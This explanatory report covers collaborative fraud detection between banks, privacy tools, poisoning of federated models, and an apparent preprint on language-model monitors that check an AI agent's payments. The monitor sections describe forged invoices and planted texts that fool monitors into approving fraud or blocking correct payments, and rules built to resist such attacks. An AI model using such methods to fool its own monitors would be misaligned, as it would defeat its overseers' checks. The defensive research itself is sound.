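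Suppose a criminal has £40,000 in an account at Alder Bank. He sends £10,000 to each of four people, two with accounts at Birch Bank and two at Cedar Bank. These people, called money mules, keep £300 each and forward the rest to a company's account at a fourth bank abroad. Alder sees a customer pay four people. Birch and Cedar each see two customers receive money and pass most of it on. The company's bank sees four payments of £9,700, which could be for goods. Only someone who saw all eight payments would notice that money from one account passed through four others and ended up in a single account abroad.

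The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, explains in *Project Aurora* (2023) that each bank sees payments and checks identities only for its own customers. The payment systems that connect banks have data on many more payments but almost none on the customers. Many banks look for money laundering with fixed rules, such as an alert for cash deposits just below the amount they must report to the authorities. BIS cites estimates that 90–95% of alerts are false.

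### Aurora's simulated launderers

Aurora's team tested how much more money laundering banks could detect together than alone. They created artificial records of two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses with accounts at 29 institutions in six countries. They modelled ordinary payments on real behaviour, then added laundering schemes that lasted up to 14 days. Some schemes moved money through chains of accounts like the one above, and others split cash into deposits too small to report.

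The team compared a set of rules with four machine-learning models. Within single banks, the rules detected at most 25% of the launderers, while machine learning detected more than twice as many. The best model was a graph neural network, which learns from the connections between accounts as well as from the accounts. It detected about 80% of the launderers when it had access to payments in all six countries.

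These tests used unprotected data. For the next stage, the team wanted to use homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The encrypted records proved too large to process, even with up to 70 GB of memory. The team therefore encrypted only account identifiers and other personal details this way, and added random noise to the payment details. They also tried federated learning, with these results:

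| Arrangement | Launderers detected | Reduction in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rules within single banks | up to 25% | (baseline) |
| Protected records pooled within each country | about 60% | close to 80% |
| Protected records pooled across six countries | about 75% | 80% |
| Pooled within each country, model trained across countries | about 70% | over 75% |
| No pooled records, model trained by all banks | slightly under 70% | 40% |

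If 950 of a bank's 1,000 alerts are false, tripling the real ones and removing 80% of the false ones would leave 150 real and 190 false. Investigators would then find fraud in nearly half their cases instead of one in twenty.

Sharing accounts for only part of this improvement. BIS's claim that collaboration can detect three times as many launderers compares pooled data and machine learning with a bank that has neither. Machine learning within single banks had already more than doubled the detection rate, and pooling increased that higher rate by less than half. Machine learning within single banks also reduced false alarms by about 40%, as much as training together without pooling records did. The figures for the last two arrangements are uncertain, because BIS writes elsewhere in the report that they found about twice as many launderers as the rules, which would be a detection rate of 50%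 at most.

Banks that train a model together all learn what laundering looks like, but each bank still applies the model only to its own payments. In the £40,000 example, a better model might make Birch suspicious of its two mules, but Birch still couldn't see that the money came from one person and went to one company. The banks need to connect their records to see that.

The artificial data in BIS's *Project Aurora* had no missing fields, every bank used the same format, and the launderers never changed their tactics. Its second phase, which began in 2025, aims to test the project's methods in the real world. PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026) reported in November that five Singapore banks had begun to pool real transaction data to identify scams.

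### Training on artificial fraud

Fraud often leaves signs in a single payment, such as an unusual amount from a new account, so a shared model may help banks more with fraud than with laundering. Swift, the cooperative whose messaging network banks use for international payments, ran an experiment with 13 institutions, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo, that used federated learning to train a model on ten million artificial transactions. According to Swift (2025), the shared model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data.

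Swift's announcement gives no detection rates, so the improvement could be from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%. It doesn't give the number of false alarms either. Swift plans a second phase with real transactions.

Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, give more detail about a similar experiment. The team, which included staff of NVIDIA and three large banks, simulated five banks with 200,000 artificial transactions each, of which 0.5–0.6% were fraudulent. Each bank had a different mixture of fraud types. The researchers measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

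F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Banks that trained alone scored 0.643 on average across all types of fraud. Federated averaging raised this to 0.903, close to the 0.925 of a model trained on all the banks' records. Most of the gain came from frauds that a bank hadn't seen itself. With federated averaging, for example, banks that had mostly seen payments from suspicious locations scored above 0.94 on frauds involving new accounts and unusual amounts.

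The experiment was well suited to show such a gain because the researchers had divided the fraud types neatly between the banks. Real banks overlap more in their experience of fraud, so they would probably gain less. Roth and colleagues also assumed that every bank was honest, and they did not test poisoning.

### What each tool hides, and from whom

Banks can combine several privacy tools, each of which hides something different.

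**Private set intersection** lets two banks find the entries that appear on both their lists while hiding the rest from each other. Suppose Alder and Birch want to find the accounts they both suspect. Plain hashes would be as weak here as they were for internet addresses, since anyone can hash every possible account number. Instead, both banks scramble each entry with their own secret keys, using a method that gives the same result whichever bank goes first.

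In a toy version, a bank scrambles an account number by raising it to the power of the bank's key and keeping the remainder after division by 23. Suppose the account number is 5, Alder's key is 3 and Birch's is 7. Alder turns 5 into 10, and Birch turns 10 into 14. If Birch goes first, it turns 5 into 17, and Alder turns 17 into 14. The banks exchange their scrambled lists, scramble each other's entries again and look for matches.

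With numbers of a realistic size, neither bank can test guesses without the other's help. But Alder can add an account to its list just to find out whether Birch suspects it, and Alder can't tell whether Birch's suspicion is genuine. Swift's experiments included real-time checks on suspicious accounts. This tool would suit that task, but Swift doesn't say which tool it used. Aurora's team left private set intersection for later work.

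**Secret sharing** splits a number into parts that reveal nothing separately. Suppose three banks, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have 4, 7 and 2 cases of a certain fraud. They use arithmetic that wraps around at 100, so 104 becomes 4. Alder splits its 4 into 61 and 43, and sends the first part to one server and the second to another. Birch does the same with 88 and 19, and Cedar with 35 and 67. The first server's parts add up to 84 and the second's to 29, after wrapping. Adding these gives 113, which wraps to 13, the true total. If the two servers compared their parts, they could recover every bank's number, so different organisations should run them.

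**Protected hardware** hides data from whoever operates the computer. The processor keeps a program and its data in an isolated area and signs a statement identifying the program, so a bank can check it before sending any data. The bank still has to trust the maker of the processor, and attackers may be able to infer secrets from physical traces such as the processor's power consumption.

**Differential privacy** hides whether a particular record was in the data, even from people who see the final result. A bank or coordinator adds random noise so that, for any two sets of records *x* and *x*′ that differ in one record, and any output *y*,

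Pr[output from *x* is *y*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output from *x*′ is *y*].

A smaller ε means more noise and better protection. Suppose someone thinks a certain payment is equally likely to have been in the training data or not. At ε = 1, seeing the result can make him at most 73% sure that it was. At ε = 10, the limit is 99.995%. The noise that engineers usually add during training allows a very small chance of exceeding these limits.

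Roth and colleagues added such noise in a second experiment. The shared model scored 0.920 without it, 0.889 at ε = 50, 0.879 at ε = 10 and 0.791 at ε = 1. They describe the guarantee at ε = 10 as strong, but it sets a very loose limit on what an attacker could learn. An attacker might learn much less in practice, but that isn't guaranteed. Their method also protects each transaction separately, not a customer's whole history, which may include hundreds of transactions.

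### A wrong total that nobody can trace

Secure aggregation, the method of adding and subtracting random masks described at the start, reveals only the total. For the same three banks, let Alder and Birch agree on a mask of 50, Alder and Cedar on 20, and Birch and Cedar on 30:

- Alder: 4 + 50 + 20 = 74
- Birch: 7 − 50 + 30 = −13
- Cedar: 2 − 20 − 30 = −48

The sum is again 13. If Cedar's report gets lost, the other two add up to 61 instead of 11, because Cedar's masks no longer cancel. Practical versions therefore use secret sharing as a backup. Each bank gives the others parts of the secrets behind its masks. If it drops out, a large enough group of the others can combine their parts to remove those masks.

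Now suppose Cedar adds 1,000 to its count and reports 952. The total becomes 1,013. The coordinator may realise that this is absurd, but it can't tell who is responsible. Cedar's report of 952 looks suspicious only because the masks in this example are small. If the mask between Alder and Cedar had been −980 instead of 20, exactly the same reports would have come from an honest Cedar and a lying Alder:

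- Alder: 1,004 + 50 − 980 = 74
- Birch: 7 − 50 + 30 = −13
- Cedar: 2 + 980 − 30 = 952

If the masks are drawn evenly from the whole range of numbers, both explanations fit the reports equally well. The banks could find out which is true by revealing their masks, but that would also reveal their counts. Hiding contributions therefore conflicts with checking them, and the problem is worse with model updates, where a false total may not even look strange.

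Roth and colleagues suggest adding secure aggregation to their system so that it no longer depends on participants being honest. Secure aggregation can protect banks from a coordinator that tries to learn their private information, but by itself it makes a dishonest bank harder to catch.

### Proving that a hidden number is allowed

A bank can prove that its number lies in an allowed range without revealing it. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017) designed an efficient way to do this in *Prio*, a system in which two or more servers collect statistics through secret sharing. Suppose the banks agree that nobody may report more than 15 cases:

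1. Cedar writes its count as four binary digits, so 2 becomes 0010. It splits each digit into two random-looking parts and sends one part to each server.
2. The servers need to check that each digit *d* really is 0 or 1, which is true only if *d* × (*d* − 1) = 0. They can add hidden numbers by adding the parts, but they can't multiply them that way.
3. Cedar therefore does the multiplications for them. It draws one curve through all the values of *d* and another through all the values of *d* − 1, multiplies the two curves, and sends the servers the product, also in two parts.
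4. The servers choose a random point that Cedar couldn't have predicted, and check that the product is correct there. They find out only whether it is.
5. They also check that the product curve is zero at each of the four digits. If both checks succeed, they add Cedar's count to the total, and otherwise they leave it out.

A false product could agree with the true one at no more than eight points in this example. If the servers choose among 18 billion billion points, Cedar has practically no chance of passing the check with a false product. It can't write 1,002 in four binary digits, and if it sends a larger number in place of a digit, the check fails. The failed check identifies the bank that broke the rule without revealing what it reported.

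Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh found that their proofs were about a hundred times faster than conventional ones. The contributions stay hidden as long as at least one server is honest, but the total is reliable only if every server is honest, because a dishonest server could, for example, add 1,000 to its own part of the total.

Mozilla has tested Prio for collecting statistics from Firefox, and Apple and Google used a version of it for statistics from their Covid-19 exposure notifications. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has been working on a common protocol for such systems, and a newer version of Prio, called Prio3, is one of the methods designed for it. These systems collect fairly simple statistics from many devices. Prio's proofs are a type of zero-knowledge proof. Aurora's team listed zero-knowledge proofs as worth investigating later but did not test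 them, and Swift's announcement doesn't mention them.

A range proof can't detect a lie within the range, because it doesn't show that the reported cases are real. If Cedar reports 15 cases instead of 2, its proof is still valid, and the total doubles from 13 to 26. If it reports 0, it hides both of its cases. Lowering the maximum limits how much a bank can exaggerate, but it also excludes an honest bank if a surge in fraud pushes its count above the maximum.

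### Limits on hidden model updates

Members can also prove that their model updates stay within limits. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2023) adds such proofs to secure aggregation with a single server. Each member sends its masked update and commitments, which are codes that fix the hidden numbers without revealing them. It then proves either that each committed number is within a limit or that the length of the whole update is. The server can combine the commitments to check that they match the total, so a member can't give a proof for one update and send another.

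In the earlier example of federated averaging, a university returned a weight of −1.5 and brought the average to zero. The round began at 2.0 and would have ended at 2.04 if every member had been honest. If members may change the weight by at most 0.5, the university can't go lower than 1.5, so the average is 0.90 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.8. The university can still push the weight down again in the next round. The coordinator also has to limit how many records a member may claim, or the university could claim more and give its 1.5 a larger share of the average.

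*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2022) allows a wider choice of checks. Each member splits its update into secret shares for all the other members, who check the update together with the server. The check can be any agreed calculation on the update, such as a comparison with a public reference. With 100 members, ten of them hostile, a round of training on handwritten digits took 2.4 seconds, and the model was as accurate as one trained without an attack.

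Such checks require a lot of communication and computation for large models. A member of a group of 100 has to send 99 shares, each as long as the update. For a model the size of the engine monitor, with 30,018 parameters, that is about 3 million numbers per round, compared with 30,018 under plain averaging. RoFL's proofs have to cover every parameter, so they take longer for larger models.

These proofs show that an update passes the agreed check, but not that it came from honest training. A bank can label its accomplices' payments as legitimate, train normally and prove that the resulting update is within the limits. An update of ordinary size that carries a backdoor would also pass, just as a backdoor survived clipping in the oilfield experiment. Rules such as Krum and the median compare members' updates with one another, so they would have to be computed jointly on many hidden updates.

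### Checks inside protected hardware

Protected hardware makes updates easier to compare. Members encrypt their updates so that only the program inside the hardware's isolated area can read them. The program can run Krum, the median or any other test on the actual numbers, and release only the combined model. This should take much less computation than the cryptographic proofs, but a weakness in the processor could expose every update at once.

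Dave and Santhanagopalan (2024), in *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech*, describe a plan for Swift's experiment that uses both protected hardware and secure aggregation. The banks would train on their own records and send their updates to a coordinator in the protected area, where secure aggregation would hide which bank had contributed what. If one protection failed, the banks would still have the other. But if the updates are still masked when they reach the coordinator, it can't compare them. Dave and Santhanagopalan don't mention any check for false updates. To add one, Swift could give the coordinator access to the individual updates or require proofs from the banks.

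### Poisoning under cover of noise

Banks can also hide their updates by adding noise before sending them, which is called local differential privacy. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tests how this noise affects poisoning. The experiments used image recognition with 20 members, and the hostile ones tried to make the shared model useless.

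With plain averaging, two hostile members raised the error rate on handwritten digits from 5% to 89%, about as bad as guessing at random. They estimated what the honest members would send and chose their own updates to move the average to a harmful target, much as the university did with its −1.5. The attack worked even when they added noise to that target, as the privacy method required.

The robust rules from the previous section didn't stop attackers who could intercept the honest members' noisy updates and design their own to fit among them. Under Multi-Krum, three hostile members out of 20 raised the error rate above 60% with two of the three privacy methods, and four raised it to nearly 80%, although Wang and colleagues had set the rule to withstand eight. Under the trimmed mean, three raised the error rate on handwritten digits to as much as 90%. Less adaptable attackers did much less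 damage. On pictures of clothing, three of them raised the error rate under Multi-Krum from 22% to 31% at most.

Noise helps attackers because it spreads the honest updates further apart. Suppose a model has 30,000 parameters and each honest member adds noise of about 0.01 to each parameter. An honest update is then about 0.01 × √30,000 = 1.7 from its noise-free value, so a hostile update at the same distance doesn't stand out. If the coordinator averages ten updates, three of them hostile, the hostile ones can together move the model by 3 × 1.7 / 10 = 0.5 in a direction the attackers choose. The noise from the seven honest members moves it almost as far, but in a different random direction each round. Over 100 rounds, the noise partly cancels and moves the model by about 5, while the attackers can move it by about 50 by pushing the same way every round.

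When Wang and colleagues added much more noise (ε = 0.75), one or two hostile members out of 20 could attack the two more vulnerable privacy methods very effectively, despite the robust rules. The third method resisted attacks better on simple images. Uneven data also made attacks easier under Multi-Krum, which suggests that banks that see different kinds of fraud may be more vulnerable. The exact numbers may not apply to payment records, since all the tests used images.

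The noise can also prevent the coordinator from checking updates one at a time. With one of the privacy methods, each member replaces every parameter with one of two permitted values, so a single update doesn't work as a model and its length is uninformative. The coordinator may get only one chance to train the model, because every round uses up part of the privacy limit the members agreed to. Wang and colleagues point out that if an attacker ruins the model, the coordinator can't easily ask honest members who have reached their limit to start again.

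## Language-model monitors that check payments

A company that lets an AI agent pay its invoices can inspect every monitor's verdict, so unlike the banks, it doesn't have to check contributions it can't see. But if its monitors are language models, they may all be wrong for the same reason, like the three that approved a fraud because they had read the same forged invoice. In a preprint from October 2026, Zanolini measured which monitors an attacker can fool together and used the results to decide which monitors' approval should be enough for a payment.

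### Twelve monitors, three sources

In the experiment, an AI agent proposes a payment and attaches a short justification. The user has named the supplier but not the amount or the account number, so the monitors have to look these up in the invoice e-mail, the supplier's record in the company's accounting system, or the supplier's web portal.

The monitors run on four small language models: Meta's Llama, Mistral's Ministral, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. Zanolini paired each model with each source to make twelve monitors. Each monitor reads the user's request, the proposed payment, the justification and its one source, then approves or rejects the payment. A program called the gateway collects the verdicts and applies a fixed rule to decide whether to pay.

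The attacker wants either to get a fraudulent payment approved or to block a correct one. Text in the justification reaches all twelve monitors, while a forged source reaches only the four that read it. Zanolini repeated each attack on at least 20 payments. The monitors that gave the wrong verdict at least half the time are that attack's fooled set. The fooled sets of all the attacks make up a fail-prone system, which is a list of the groups of monitors that may fail together.

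### Why votes fail on a three-by-three grid

In the grid of nine monitors described at the start of the report, an attacker who forges the invoice and has a text that fools model A controls five of the nine votes:

| | Invoice | Accounting record | Portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Model B | wrong | right | right |
| Model C | wrong | right | right |

With those five votes, the attacker can win a majority for a fraudulent payment or block a correct one, which then has only four approvals. A good rule would have to refuse the fraudulent payment with five approvals and make the correct one with four, but no minimum number of approvals can do both.

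Giving some monitors more weight doesn't help. The attacker can choose any of nine combinations of one model and one source, and each monitor is wrong in five of them. If the weights add up to 1, the wrong monitors have an average of 5/9 across the nine combinations, however the designer divides the weight. In at least one combination they have 5/9 or more, which leaves at most 4/9 for the others. No threshold works in that case, because it would have to be above 5/9 to stop the fraud and no higher than 4/9 to let the correct payment through.

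The gateway can do better by checking whether one bad model and one bad source could account for all the approvals. Model A and the invoice could account for approvals from the five wrong monitors, since each of the five runs on that model or reads that source, so the gateway refuses to pay. No such pair could account for approvals from all of the other four. Model B and the accounting record, for example, account for three of them, but not for the monitor that runs on model C and reads the portal. At least one of the four must be right, so the gateway can pay.

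Majority voting works again if the grid of models and sources is large enough. With four models and four sources, one bad model and one bad source affect seven of the 16 monitors, so the majority still gives the right answer. The experiment used four models and only three sources, so the same two faults affect six of the 12 monitors, which is half, and the vote still fails.

### Separate lists for approving and blocking

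The grid assumes that an attacker who can fool a monitor into approving a fraud can also fool it into blocking a correct payment. Zanolini tested this in a pre-registered pilot with 2,200 cases, with the hypotheses and pass marks fixed before any model had answered. Two sets on the combined list of fooled sets together included all twelve monitors. By the earlier argument for fail-prone systems, no rule could therefore be right in every case, and under the plan the larger follow-up study did not go ahead.

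Every attack that reliably got a fraud approved fooled only monitors that read a single source. The largest sets of monitors fooled into blocking had eight to ten members, spread over several models and all three sources. The two sets that together covered the whole pool had both been fooled into blocking. Neither attack could get a fraud approved, so the pair didn't create the dilemma that makes every rule fail.

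Zanolini therefore kept two lists, one of approve-fooled sets and one of reject-fooled sets. A rule that approves no frauds and blocks no correct payments exists only if

*A* ∪ *R* ≠ *M* for every approve-fooled set *A* and every reject-fooled set *R*,

where *M* is the set of all monitors. In other words, no set from the first list and set from the second may together include everybody. If they do, the monitors that still approve a correct payment when the attacker fools *R* all belong to *A*, so he could get exactly the same approvals for a fraud.

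Two pools of three monitors show the difference. Suppose the attacker can either forge one source or plant one note that persuades language models to reject a payment. Some of the monitors are rule engines, ordinary programs that compare amounts and account numbers and aren't affected by persuasive text.

- **One language model and two rule engines, each with its own source.** A planted note leaves two approvals for a correct payment, and a forged source produces one approval for a fraud. A rule that requires two approvals works.
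- **Two language models and one rule engine.** A planted note can persuade both models to reject a correct payment, so only the engine approves. If the attacker forges the engine's source instead, only the engine approves the fraud. No rule can tell these cases apart.

When the condition holds, the gateway can pay unless all the approvers belong to one approve-fooled set. If each such set consists of the readers of one source, the gateway can pay when the approvers have read at least two different sources.

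### Counting sources instead of votes

Zanolini worked out the two lists after seeing the pilot data, so the lists had to be tested on new data. The confirmation study, also pre-registered, had 6,560 cases with new payments and stronger attacks. Fraud was again confined to the readers of one source, in 99.9% of 3,120 cases. During attack development, text in the justification never got its target to approve more than 8.3% of frauds.

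The experiment's design partly guarantees this result, because a forged invoice can't fool a monitor that never sees it. The more informative finding is that text every monitor could read failed to persuade them to approve fraud. The confirmation study is better evidence of this than the pilot, because the program that developed the pilot's attacks had almost no feedback for improving them.

Blocking correct payments was much easier. All 38 texts aimed at one or two models led Ministral to reject at least half of the payments they targeted, averaged over its three sources. Seventeen of them had this effect on Qwen, nine on Llama and none on Gemma, the smallest model.

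These attacks are hard for a vote to handle. A forged source can produce four wrong approvals, so a rule that only counts approvals must require at least five. But an attack that fools eight to ten monitors into blocking a correct payment leaves only two to four approvals. Those two to four monitors had usually read at least two sources, so a rule that counts sources would usually still allow the payment.

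Zanolini compared the rules on attacks that had played no part in choosing their settings:

| Rule for paying | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers have read at least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Enough votes, weighted by each monitor's accuracy | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| At least 5 of 12 approve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| At least 7 of 12 approve | 0% | 57.1% |
| All 12 approve | 0% | 99.3% |

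The second rule, the best of those that count votes, resembles the weighted rule for radio sensors. The 95% interval for its disadvantage was 3.3 to 9.8 percentage points. In a harder test, the settings were chosen without any of the attacks aimed at one of the four models. The disadvantage was then 3.6 to 5.3 points, and in three of four cases it was below the plan's five-point threshold for a meaningful difference. Nearly all the payments in these tests were under attack, so a company would block far fewer in normal business.

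Frauds got through the two-source rule only when one source was forged and a monitor reading a different source made a chance mistake. A stricter rule required that, for every source, at least two approvers had not read it. This rule stopped those frauds too, but it blocked 13.2% of correct payments.

### The attack that left only one source

The confirmation study's most demanding prediction was that the condition would hold for every measured attack. It failed because one text developed against Gemma fooled ten of the twelve monitors into blocking. The two monitors that still approved were Qwen and Gemma reading the invoice, and a forged invoice could make the same two approve a fraud, so no rule can handle both attacks with these twelve monitors. Six other texts had been developed to break the condition by fooling two models at once, but none did.

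The failure was fairly close. Qwen's invoice reader had rejected 40% of the payments, so it didn't count as fooled, and the condition held in 75% of random resamples, when 80% was required. But Zanolini had committed in advance to treating this outcome as a negative result, and did so. The two-source rule's 0.9% is an average over many attacks, so it doesn't guarantee that the rule will withstand the worst one.

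The plan also included a second pool with a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine that compares the payment with the accounting record. The engine still approved under the attack that had broken the condition, so the approvals came from two sources and the gateway paid. With the engine, the condition held in every resample. Counting sources then blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote.

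One engine is not enough against an attacker who can persuade all the language models. The attacker could get them to reject a correct payment, leaving only the engine to approve it, as in the second pool of three. To keep paying correctly when the attacker can also forge *b* sources, the company needs 2*b* + 1 monitors that text can't persuade, each with its own source, so it needs three if the attacker can forge one source.

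Zanolini concedes that three rule engines could approve these payments without any language models. But a rule engine needs records with fixed fields. An invoice e-mail has to be read before anyone can compare the amount in it, and a contract clause or a change to a program may have no fixed fields.

A simpler defence against the blocking texts is to hide the justification from the monitors. When Zanolini did this, no text raised any model's rejection rate by more than five percentage points above its normal level. This is unsurprising, since the monitors no longer saw the text. But an attacker could still plant instructions in a source.

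### Frontier models on the same payments

To test whether larger models are harder to fool, Zanolini gave 340 of the pilot's cases to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, the older Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model DeepSeek-V3.2. These runs weren't pre-registered.

Opus, Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on every verdict across 340 cases with three sources each. They were wrong whenever their own source had been forged and right otherwise. Argon differed from them once, when a planted note led it to block a correct payment.

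DeepSeek behaved more like the small models. It rejected 45% of correct payments when the justification contained blocking text, and approved 42% of frauds when its source contained a notice that the supplier's account had changed. With three DeepSeek monitors, the best rule that kept fraud out still blocked 34.5% of correct payments. With Opus and Astra, even a majority vote made no mistakes, so counting sources had no advantage. The two-source rule is most useful when an attacker can persuade some of the monitors but not all.

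Most of these attacks had been developed against the small models, so the results may make the large ones look more resistant than they are. Zanolini tailored attacks only to Opus, for about $76. In the main attempt, none of 640 verdicts on new payments was wrong. There were 320 verdicts for each of the attacker's two aims, so an error rate of up to 1.2% for each aim would still be consistent with that result. Someone who spent more might also find a better attack.

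A second attempt accidentally revealed a weakness when Opus rejected 11 of 40 correct payments because the invoice e-mail contained a line that looked like a trace of tampering. In a follow-up test, Opus rejected 30% of payments with such a line and none with a neutral line. Astra, Argon and DeepSeek rejected none in either case. Such suspicion is reasonable, but an attacker can use it to delay payments. Unlike a rule that requires every monitor's approval, the two-source rule tolerates it as long as only one source looks suspicious.

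### Limits of the payment experiment

All of these results come from one author and one invented task with fictional suppliers. Before any attacks, Llama approved six of 20 obvious frauds when it read the accounting record, so Zanolini rewrote the instructions for all the monitors. Zanolini acknowledges in the preprint that the new instructions probably helped to make the results on fraud so clean.

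The three sources were designed to be independent, but a real company's sources may not be. If one billing system produces both a supplier's invoices and its portal, an intruder in that system can forge both sources and defeat the two-source rule. The agent also had to show every monitor the same payment. If it could show them different versions, the company would need a stricter condition, as in Byzantine agreement.

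For every payment, the monitors could look up the right answer. Zanolini expects similar results for refunds or requests for access to a system, but hasn't tested either. The condition doesn't cover judgements on which honest monitors may disagree, such as whether an e-mail is appropriate. The monitors also can't stop a payment that nobody should have requested if it matches all the records.

### Do better models make the same mistakes?

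Language models often make the same mistakes even when no attacker is involved. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, most on multiple-choice questions. In one collection of models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger collection, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two models from different companies gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, but such close agreement would also be expected if one were a copy of the other, as some antivirus engines are.

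Shared mistakes reduce the value of a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By the formula given earlier for correlated monitors, nine such models count as

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

independent ones, and no number of additional models with the same correlation would count as more than 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for nine independent judges of the same quality. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges.

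On legal questions, a panel of models did worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% accuracy for a majority vote of 15 models and 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority did not always choose that answer.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. How often two models agree is a poor measure of shared mistakes, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this chance agreement and still found that mistakes became more similar as models improved. They also found that models judging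 other models' answers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A monitor may therefore be more likely to overlook an agent's mistakes if it runs on a similar model.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the same pattern in newer models. When asked to pick the better of two answers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five small open models were right 66% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.20.

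A high correlation doesn't make the better models a worse choice. If two judges are each wrong with probability *e* and their errors have correlation ρ, they are both wrong with probability

*e*² + ρ*e*(1 − *e*).

This means two of the large models would both be wrong 4.8% of the time, and two of the small ones 16% of the time. But two independent judges as accurate as the large models would both be wrong only 0.6% of the time, so the second large model adds much less than its accuracy suggests. When Hossain and colleagues combined six large models with the five small ones, the number of effective judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three large models alone.

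*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) points out that mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the correlation. This matters most for good models, because they make few mistakes of their own. Suppose that 3% of the answers in a key are wrong, and that two judges independently misjudge 5% of cases. Their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.33, although their real mistakes are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that mistakes in the key made little difference, but they tested this on the small models.

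Two other studies found less overlap among the best models. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12, while the weaker models averaged 0.90. That study had only 62 tasks. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a test of common sense, found the most overlap among weaker open models and the least for Claude Opus 4.7. It measured overlap as the number of questions that both models failed divided by the number that at least one failed. This measure tends to be lower for models that rarely fail, even when their errors are independent. Two models with independent errors would overlap by 33% if each failed half the questions, but by only 5% if each failed a tenth.

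Better models seem to agree more in their mistakes when they answer multiple-choice questions and when they judge answers, but this may not hold for every task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also reports strongly correlated errors in forecasting, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

Using models from different companies gives only limited protection. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 combinations of models and instructions for checking product data and found that errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference, and Hossain and colleagues found opposite effects in two datasets.

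All these studies measured ordinary mistakes, which may be a poor guide to which models an attacker can fool together. In Zanolini's confirmation study, monitors that erred together on normal payments were no more likely than others to be fooled together under attack. The rank correlation between the two was −0.11, while the correlation between reading the same source and being fooled together was 0.70. A company can use ordinary error rates to decide how many models are worth paying for, but it has to test the models under attack and check where each one gets its evidence to find out which will fail together.

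## Language-model agents that must agree without a coordinator

The payment monitors all reported to one gateway, which counted their verdicts and acted on the result. In a group without a coordinator, each member collects and counts the others' findings itself, so a hostile member can make the counts differ.

Suppose the hospital, the bank, the university and an airport each run a monitor, and all four are connected to the same supplier. They have agreed to disconnect the supplier if at least three of the monitors report an intrusion through its systems. Disconnecting only works if all four do it, because an intruder who can still get into one network can reach the others from there. The hospital and the bank report an intrusion, and the university reports none. An attacker who controls the airport's monitor tells the hospital and the bank that it has seen an intrusion, and tells the university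 that it hasn't. The hospital and the bank each count three reports and disconnect, but the university counts two and stays connected.

Researchers call this *equivocation*. A trusted coordinator would prevent it, but four organisations may have nobody they all trust, and a dishonest coordinator could equivocate too. Without a coordinator they trust, the organisations need a procedure that gives every honest member the same list of findings, so that they all act the same way.

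### Why three members fail and four succeed

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, simplified the task by looking at one sender at a time. When a member sends its report to the rest, two conditions must hold:

1. All honest recipients settle on the same report.
2. If the sender is honest, they settle on the report it sent.

Three members can't guarantee both conditions if one of them may be lying. Suppose the hospital tells the bank "intrusion", but the university tells the bank that it heard "no intrusion" from the hospital. Either the university is lying about what it heard, or the hospital told them different things, and the bank can't tell which because it receives the same messages in both cases. If the university is lying, the second condition requires the bank to settle on "intrusion", so the bank must do that whenever it receives these messages. By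 the same reasoning, the university must settle on "no intrusion" if it heard that from the hospital. A lying hospital can therefore make the other two settle on different answers.

Larger groups have the same problem if a third of their members may be lying. If six members could withstand two liars, then three organisations could each run two of those members and so withstand one dishonest organisation, which is impossible. In general, a group that must withstand *f* Byzantine members needs

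*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

members, whereas an honest majority can be enough when there is a trusted coordinator.

With four members, each recipient tells the other two what it heard from the sender, then takes the majority of the three versions it has. If the hospital honestly reports an intrusion and the airport lies about it, the bank and the university each hear "intrusion" twice and "no intrusion" once, so they settle on "intrusion". If the hospital is the liar and tells only the airport "no intrusion", the three recipients honestly pass on what they heard, so each has the same three versions and settles on "intrusion".

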